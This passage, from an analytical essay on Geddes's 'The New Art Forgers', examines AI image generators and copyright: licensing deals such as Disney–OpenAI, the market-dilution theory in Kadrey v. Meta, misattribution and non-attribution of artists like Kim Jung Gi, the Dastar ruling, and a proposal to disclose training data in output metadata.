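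Licensing helps least with the uses Geddes cares about most. A copyright owner is likely to refuse permission for a mocking or political version of its character, and a filter that enforces the license will block that version. Sag also concedes, in a 2025 article for ProMarket, that licensing training data works only for large content owners. Sag's concession was only about data, but small artists might also struggle to negotiate with an AI company over characters. Sag can reply that the realistic alternative to licensing is a company facing ruinous damages, not a free tool that draws everything.

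### How image tools treat characters now

Disney and OpenAI gave Sag's theory an early test on December 11, 2025, when they announced a three-year license for OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and ChatGPT's image generator to depict Disney characters. The license covered more than 200 Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars characters, including Captain America, but not actors' likenesses. Sag told Fortune (2025) that AI companies must either filter aggressively or make deals like this one, which he elsewhere called "the template for the future".

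The deal between Disney and OpenAI lasted just over three months. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora, and the two companies began to wind down their partnership, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). OpenAI was simplifying its range of products, so the end of the deal does not show that licensing had failed. Disney said it would keep working with AI platforms, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). But fans had permission to use the characters only while it suited both companies, whereas fair use does not depend on a company's product plans.

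Disney's next deal was narrower. In November 2026, it announced that Adobe would build custom image models for Disney's creative teams, according to gen-ai.news' *Disney bets on Adobe's Firefly to create brand-safe AI models* (2026). The deal gives Disney's staff a new tool but doesn't help fans who want to portray Captain America differently.

Filters still let many protected characters through. *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий* (2026), from the Russian film site Фильм Про, reports on tests of 15 popular models by the start-up VN.ai. Every model produced protected characters at least once, even when the prompt did not name them. Midjourney, which Disney and Universal sued in 2025, produced them most often. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 improved a lot after Hollywood studios sent legal demands. VN.ai sells checks of this kind, so it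 has an interest in finding problems.

These results don't refute Geddes's complaint, because a filter can miss a copy and still refuse a parody. VN.ai also counted breaches of "brand safety", such as showing a character in a violent scene, and found them in 37 percent of the prompts given to Midjourney. A studio would call those failures, but some could be lawful satire. To test her argument, researchers would need to collect requests that copyright lawyers considered fair and count how many each tool refused.

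Blocking characters also does not stop a tool from imitating an artist's style, which copyright does not protect. ChatGPT's new image generator set off a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. In April 2025, Geddes posted on Bluesky to recommend an essay about the generator's "diluting effect" on the studio's "distinctive aesthetic".

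## The case for crediting artists instead of widening copyright

In *The New Art Forgers*, Geddes argues that people should stay free to imitate a style like Studio Ghibli's, with or without AI. She asks Congress to make AI developers disclose whose work they trained on, so that artists receive credit. She opposes a theory that would instead give copyright owners more control.

### From market dilution to "substitutive similarity"

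That theory is market dilution, which holds that AI output harms authors by flooding their market, even when no output resembles a particular work. The US Copyright Office supported it in a May 2025 report on AI training, giving the example that if thousands of AI-generated romances go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model was trained on. The Office's reports do not bind judges, but a month later Vince Chhabria, a federal trial judge in California, took up the same theory in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

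Thirteen authors had sued Meta for copying their books to train its language model, Llama. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) says Meta got the books from "shadow libraries", which offer copyrighted works for free download. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) describes Judge Chhabria repeatedly asking the lawyers whether AI content could flood the market. He ruled for Meta because the authors had presented "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all", as quoted by Barry Sookman (2025). Publishers Weekly reported that he said the ruling meant only that these authors had "made the wrong arguments", not that Meta's training was lawful. He also expected dilution to make most unlicensed training illegal. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows AI copyright cases,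 classed that remark as dicta, meaning the decision did not depend on it.

Geddes fears that this reasoning will replace substantial similarity with what she calls substitutive similarity, under which infringement would depend on whether a new work competes with an older one rather than whether it copies protected expression. She reads Judge Chhabria as proposing a sliding scale, in which a single competing work would still have to be substantially similar to infringe, but a defendant who produced millions could infringe with less similarity. Any new work "similar enough" to existing ones, including work made by people, would then be at risk.

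In Judge Chhabria's ruling, Llama's output mattered only to Meta's fair use defense, under the fourth factor. Meta had copied whole books before Llama produced anything, so nobody needed to compare the output with them to establish copying. Testers could not get Llama to reproduce more than fifty words of any of the books. Geddes concedes that the judge was discussing fair use, and she quotes him on works that compete with the originals "even if those works aren't themselves infringing". Yet her abstract says he argues that outputs can infringe without substantial similarity, which goes further than the ruling does. Market dilution gives nobody a claim against a novelist who reads fifty romances and then writes her own, because she has copied no protected expression and does not need a fair use defense.

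A narrower version of the worry is harder to dismiss. If lawful competition from a model's output can defeat the developer's fair use defense, authors gain some control over books that take nothing protected from theirs. An appeals court resisted a similar result in 1992. A company called Accolade had copied Sega's game programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Accolade's games competed with Sega's, but the court held that the copying was fair, partly because copyright should not stop rivals from offering new works. Geddes also cites a 2004 article by the law professor Christopher Yoo on the importance of letting close substitutes enter a market.

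Judge Chhabria's answer is that no earlier use of copied works came close to this one's potential to flood a market, because a language model can generate millions of works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity that went into the originals. He also argued that lost sales reduce authors' incentive to write whether or not the competing book shares any sentences with theirs. The wording of the Copyright Act gives him some support, since the fourth factor does not explicitly require market harm to come from similar copies.

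Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Use and AI Training*, point out that both judges found the training highly transformative on the facts before them. They disagreed about competition. Judge Alsup compared the plaintiff authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce rival books. Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison because no schoolchild can produce books as fast as an AI model can. Geddes mentions *Bartz* only in her footnotes, although the ruling suggests that the shift she fears is far from general.

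The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* in September 2026, but its decision does not settle this disagreement either. ROSS had used Thomson Reuters's material to build a search tool that directed lawyers to existing court opinions. The tool did not generate new works that could flood a market.

### Misattribution and non-attribution

Geddes's main example is Kim Jung Gi, a South Korean illustrator famous for drawing intricate scenes from memory in front of an audience. He died on October 3, 2022, aged 47. Three days later, a French developer known as 5you released a model trained on Kim's drawings and asked its users to credit 5you. Kim's fans were outraged, and the developer received death threats. Geddes thinks 5you probably did not infringe copyright if the model's pictures were not substantially similar to any of Kim's, but she identifies two other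 harms.

One is misattribution, which would occur if somebody sold a picture from the model as Kim's own work. Buyers would be paying for a fake, and a bad or offensive picture could damage his reputation. This has happened to living artists and writers. Tomer Hanuka, an artist in New York, found 400 imitations for sale under his name. The author Jane Friedman found books under her name on Amazon that she had not written. Amazon at first declined to remove them because she had not registered her name as a trademark, but it relented after she went to the press.

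The other harm is non-attribution. The picture circulates under the user's name, or under no name, and nobody says anything false about Kim. But people who have never heard of him may assume that the user or 5you invented the style. A label saying that the picture is AI-generated would help against misattribution, but addressing non-attribution also requires a statement that the model learned from Kim's work.

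Geddes hopes that such a statement would lead some people to the artist. She notes that almost a third of the 80 million *The Lord of the Rings* books sold since 1938 were bought between 2001 and 2003, when the films came out. But people who enjoyed the films still had a reason to buy the books, whereas someone with a free picture in Kim's style may not want to pay for one of Kim's. Credit may therefore bring in the least money where AI output replaces an artist's work, which is the situation that worries her most. She has better evidence that creators value credit for its own sake. In experiments by Christopher Sprigman, Buccafusco and Zachary Burns, many creators were willing to give up money for it.

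### What existing law covers

American law gives artists little right to credit. The Visual Artists Rights Act covers paintings, drawings, prints and sculptures only if there are 200 signed copies or fewer. It also covers some exhibition photographs. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to remove an author's name from a work when they know, or should know, that this will assist infringement. That ban doesn't apply to a new picture in Kim's style, because the picture never carried his name.

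Artists managed without such a right partly because few people could imitate them well. Many professions also punish members who take credit for others' work. French chefs may stop sharing recipes with a colleague who uses one without acknowledgment. Generative AI makes imitation easy, and shaming has no effect on a model. Kim's fans could shame 5you, but they could not trace every picture users made with the model.

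Trademark law comes closest to filling the gap. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, forbids false statements of origin in commerce. It prohibits passing off, which would include selling an AI picture as Kim's. Before 2003, authors also used it against reverse passing off, in which someone sells another person's work as their own.

The Supreme Court sharply limited those claims in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had let the copyright lapse on a television series about the Second World War. Dastar edited the series and sold it on video as its own product, without mentioning Fox. The Court held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical tapes, not the author of what is on them, so Dastar had not misrepresented the tapes' origin.

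Geddes finds this reading of the statute doubtful, since people who buy a video usually care more about who made the program than who made the tape. But she accepts the Court's practical concerns. A company that sold the film *Carmen Jones* after the copyright expired might have to credit the studio, the author of the musical, the composer of the opera and the author of the original novel. If it did, one of them might sue it for implying an endorsement.

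Geddes changed her proposed reforms before publication. In a draft of *The New Art Forgers* dated July 21, 2025, she wrote that Kim would have no remedy even if 5you sold the model's pictures as Kim's undiscovered work, and she asked Congress to overturn *Dastar*. In the published article, she says that existing claims for passing off, false endorsement and false advertising probably cover that case, and that *Dastar* should stand. Her main reform is now disclosure of training data, which supplemented the trademark proposal in the draft. She also added the attack on substitutive similarity. The draft mentioned Judge Chhabria's theory only briefly, in connection with Studio Ghibli.

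The published version is more accurate about the law. Dastar put its own name on someone else's program, whereas a forger who uses Kim's name makes a false claim about Kim. Before *Dastar*, the novelist Stephen King stopped a film company from advertising its film as *Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man*, even though it owned the film rights to his story. But Geddes did not revise the article fully, and in one passage she still says that Congress should change the definition of "origin". She also cites several rulings in which judges relied on *Dastar* to reject false advertising claims about authorship, so passing off and false endorsement look like safer grounds for Kim's estate.

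Overturning *Dastar* would have done little about non-attribution. Before that 2003 decision, the appeals court for California required a defendant to have taken substantially the whole work, and the appeals court for New York applied a test close to substantial similarity. A new picture that borrowed only Kim's style would have met neither standard.

### Credit in the metadata

Geddes proposes that Congress require AI companies to disclose copyrighted training data in each output's metadata, the information stored inside a digital file. Her sample notice for 5you's model states that the model was trained on Kim's works and that he did not endorse the output. Under her proposal, anyone could still use the model and imitate his style.

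The duty would not apply to human imitators. Geddes imagines an assistant, Inok, who learns Kim's style over many years and paints in it after his death. If the law made Inok credit Kim, it might also have to make every painter of a sleeping woman credit Manet, Titian and Giorgione. Geddes says that people who excuse Inok but not the machine reveal a bias in favor of physical labor and skill, yet her proposal also treats the two differently. A better reason for doing so is that a developer can keep a list of its training files, while no painter can list every picture that influenced her.

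She bases her proposal on the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The summary helps copyright owners enforce their rights, for example by checking whether a company respected their requests to opt out. But it covers the training content as a whole, and the Act's preamble suggests that a provider might list its main data collections. The Act is therefore a precedent for making companies disclose their sources, but it does not require a note on each picture crediting the artists whose work the picture draws on.

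Crediting artists is easy enough when one artist supplied all the training data. For a model trained on millions or billions of works, a complete list of credits would be useless to anyone looking at a single picture. Geddes compares such a list to the credits required for open-source software, which can run to tens of thousands of pages.

She considers requiring disclosure only when one owner's work makes up more than 50 percent of the training data. At most one owner could qualify, and for a general image model usually none would. Even Kim might not qualify, because developers usually make a single-artist model by adjusting a general one already trained on a vast collection. The threshold would work only if the law counted only the pictures used for the adjustment. Geddes raises another problem, which is that a tiny part of the data can account for most of a particular answer. When she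 asked Anthropic's model Claude about contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, it summarized the theory without naming Helen Nissenbaum, who developed it.

She therefore prefers to credit the sources of each output, which is technically difficult. Training converts works into numerical patterns without recording what each work contributed, and many works influence every output. Geddes is encouraged by research on tracing this influence and by ProRata.ai, a start-up working with Universal Music Group on a way to calculate each artist's share. She also cites a 2023 study which found that citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences AI search engines generated. Crediting artists is a different problem, because an image model generally has no retrieved page to link to, as a search engine does.

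Even an accurate notice might not reach viewers. Geddes admits in a footnote that metadata "can easily be removed", and elsewhere she explains that many platforms strip it automatically to make files smaller. Someone who saw an imitation of Kim's work on social media would probably not see his name.

The right to be credited looks most workable for models adapted to one artist's work and for requests that name an artist, such as a picture "in the style of Yayoi Kusama", because the developer already knows whom to credit. Most of the people whose work trained a general model would still go unnamed.

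### The limits of credit

Geddes lists seven limitations of section 43(a), and several apply equally to her own proposal. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech, although courts allow rules that require businesses to disclose information if the rules are reasonably related to preventing deception. A ban on selling fakes as Kim's work should easily survive a First Amendment challenge. A duty to name the sources of a picture from a model trained on billions of works would be harder to defend, because which works count as sources might be a matter of opinion.

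Powerful copyright owners could also use demands for credit to intimidate people whose work is merely similar. To prevent this under section 43(a), Geddes would limit the remedy to a correct label, without damages or a share of the profits, and let courts make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. She also suggests that the law cover only false statements, not omissions. Her new right could not exclude omissions, since its purpose is to penalize one. She does not specify who could enforce this right or what the penalty would be.

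Geddes considers dilution of an artist's brand perhaps the most important limitation of her proposals. In the Studio Ghibli craze of March 2025, nobody thought that the studio's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki had drawn the imitations, and most people knew where the style came from, so there was no misattribution or non-attribution to correct. But fans described losing something they loved, and Geddes accepts that a distinctive style can become a stock feature of digital pictures, much as "aspirin" went from a brand name to an ordinary word. In her 2025 conference slides, she had been less sure, writing that her proposals could not remedy dilution "if you consider this to be a harm".

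This makes it hard to accept her claim that credit would protect creative incentives as well as the dilution theory would. In the Copyright Office's example, a reader may know that a machine wrote the romance and buy it because it is cheap. Naming the human authors in the file would not recover the lost sale. Geddes could reply that copyright has never protected authors from honest competition, but she would then be arguing that they need no remedy instead of offering a better one.

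Supporters of the dilution theory still have to prove the harm. Geddes cites a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, in which a third of translators and a quarter of illustrators reported losing work to AI. This suggests real losses but does not show that unlicensed training caused them. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might also write cheap romances, so authors would need to show how many sales they lost because the developer copied their books.
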